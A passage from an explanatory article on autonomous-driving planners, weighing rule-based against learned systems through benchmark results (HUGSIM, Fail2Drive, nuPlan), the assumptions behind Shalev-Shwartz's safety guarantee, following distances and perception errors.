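The result does not show that rules beat the best learned planners, because UniAD is a fairly weak driver by current standards. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenes. HUGSIM also adds only cars and does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane. Without a map, the textbook planner left the route more often in turns because UniAD had failed to detect the road it needed.

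### An expert that knew the test

The rule-based expert in Fail2Drive lost only 1.7% of its score when the scenes changed, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to handle the new scenarios. Their benchmark does not allow learned models to train on those scenarios.

The expert also reads exact positions, which most of the learned drivers must infer from sensors. That advantage alone is not enough, because PlanT 2.0 reads them too and lost 25%. The main difference is probably that engineers had prepared the expert for the test. It would be fairer to run the old expert on the new scenes without changing its rules, or to train PlanT 2.0 on the extended expert's drives and test both on changes that neither had met.

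The result does show that engineers can easily repair a rule-based system once they know about a problem. They can write a rule for waiting at a blocked road without collecting thousands of examples, but only if they have thought of that situation.

### What a guarantee assumes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because testing alone would take too long. They put the human rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of driving and aimed for one per billion. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours of testing is 30 billion miles, over a hundred times Waymo's driverless total. They also say that any change to the planning software would mean starting the testing again. A proof about the planner does not require those miles, but it applies only to situations that meet its assumptions.

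These rules don't cover the truck with the loose load. At 20 metres per second, the car keeps 56.5 metres back in case the truck brakes. If a crate falls and stops dead, a car that holds its speed for one second and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 70 metres to stop, so it would have to brake much harder to avoid the crate. An engineer could write a rule to keep further back from loose loads, but it would work only if the car could detect them.

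Errors in perception can also cause a correct rule to fail. A car that overestimates every gap by 10% will keep only 51.4 metres away when it needs 56.5. The Uber car in Tempe detected the woman in time but kept changing its classification of her, so a distance rule that relied on its predictions would have had false inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent systems to detect each object. If each missed a dangerous object once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. However, heavy rain or glare could affect both at once, which would make the true risk much higher.

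A rule-based check on a learned planner is less ambitious and has better experimental support, since combinations of learning and rules did best in several of the nuPlan studies. The check catches a path through a detected obstacle, regardless of why the network chose that path. But the fallback can be wrong too, because slowing down is not always safe. In some of Look's scenes, another car steered towards the test vehicle. The test vehicle drove faster with UniAD's planner and had already passed when the other car arrived, but with the textbook planner it drove more slowly and was hit.
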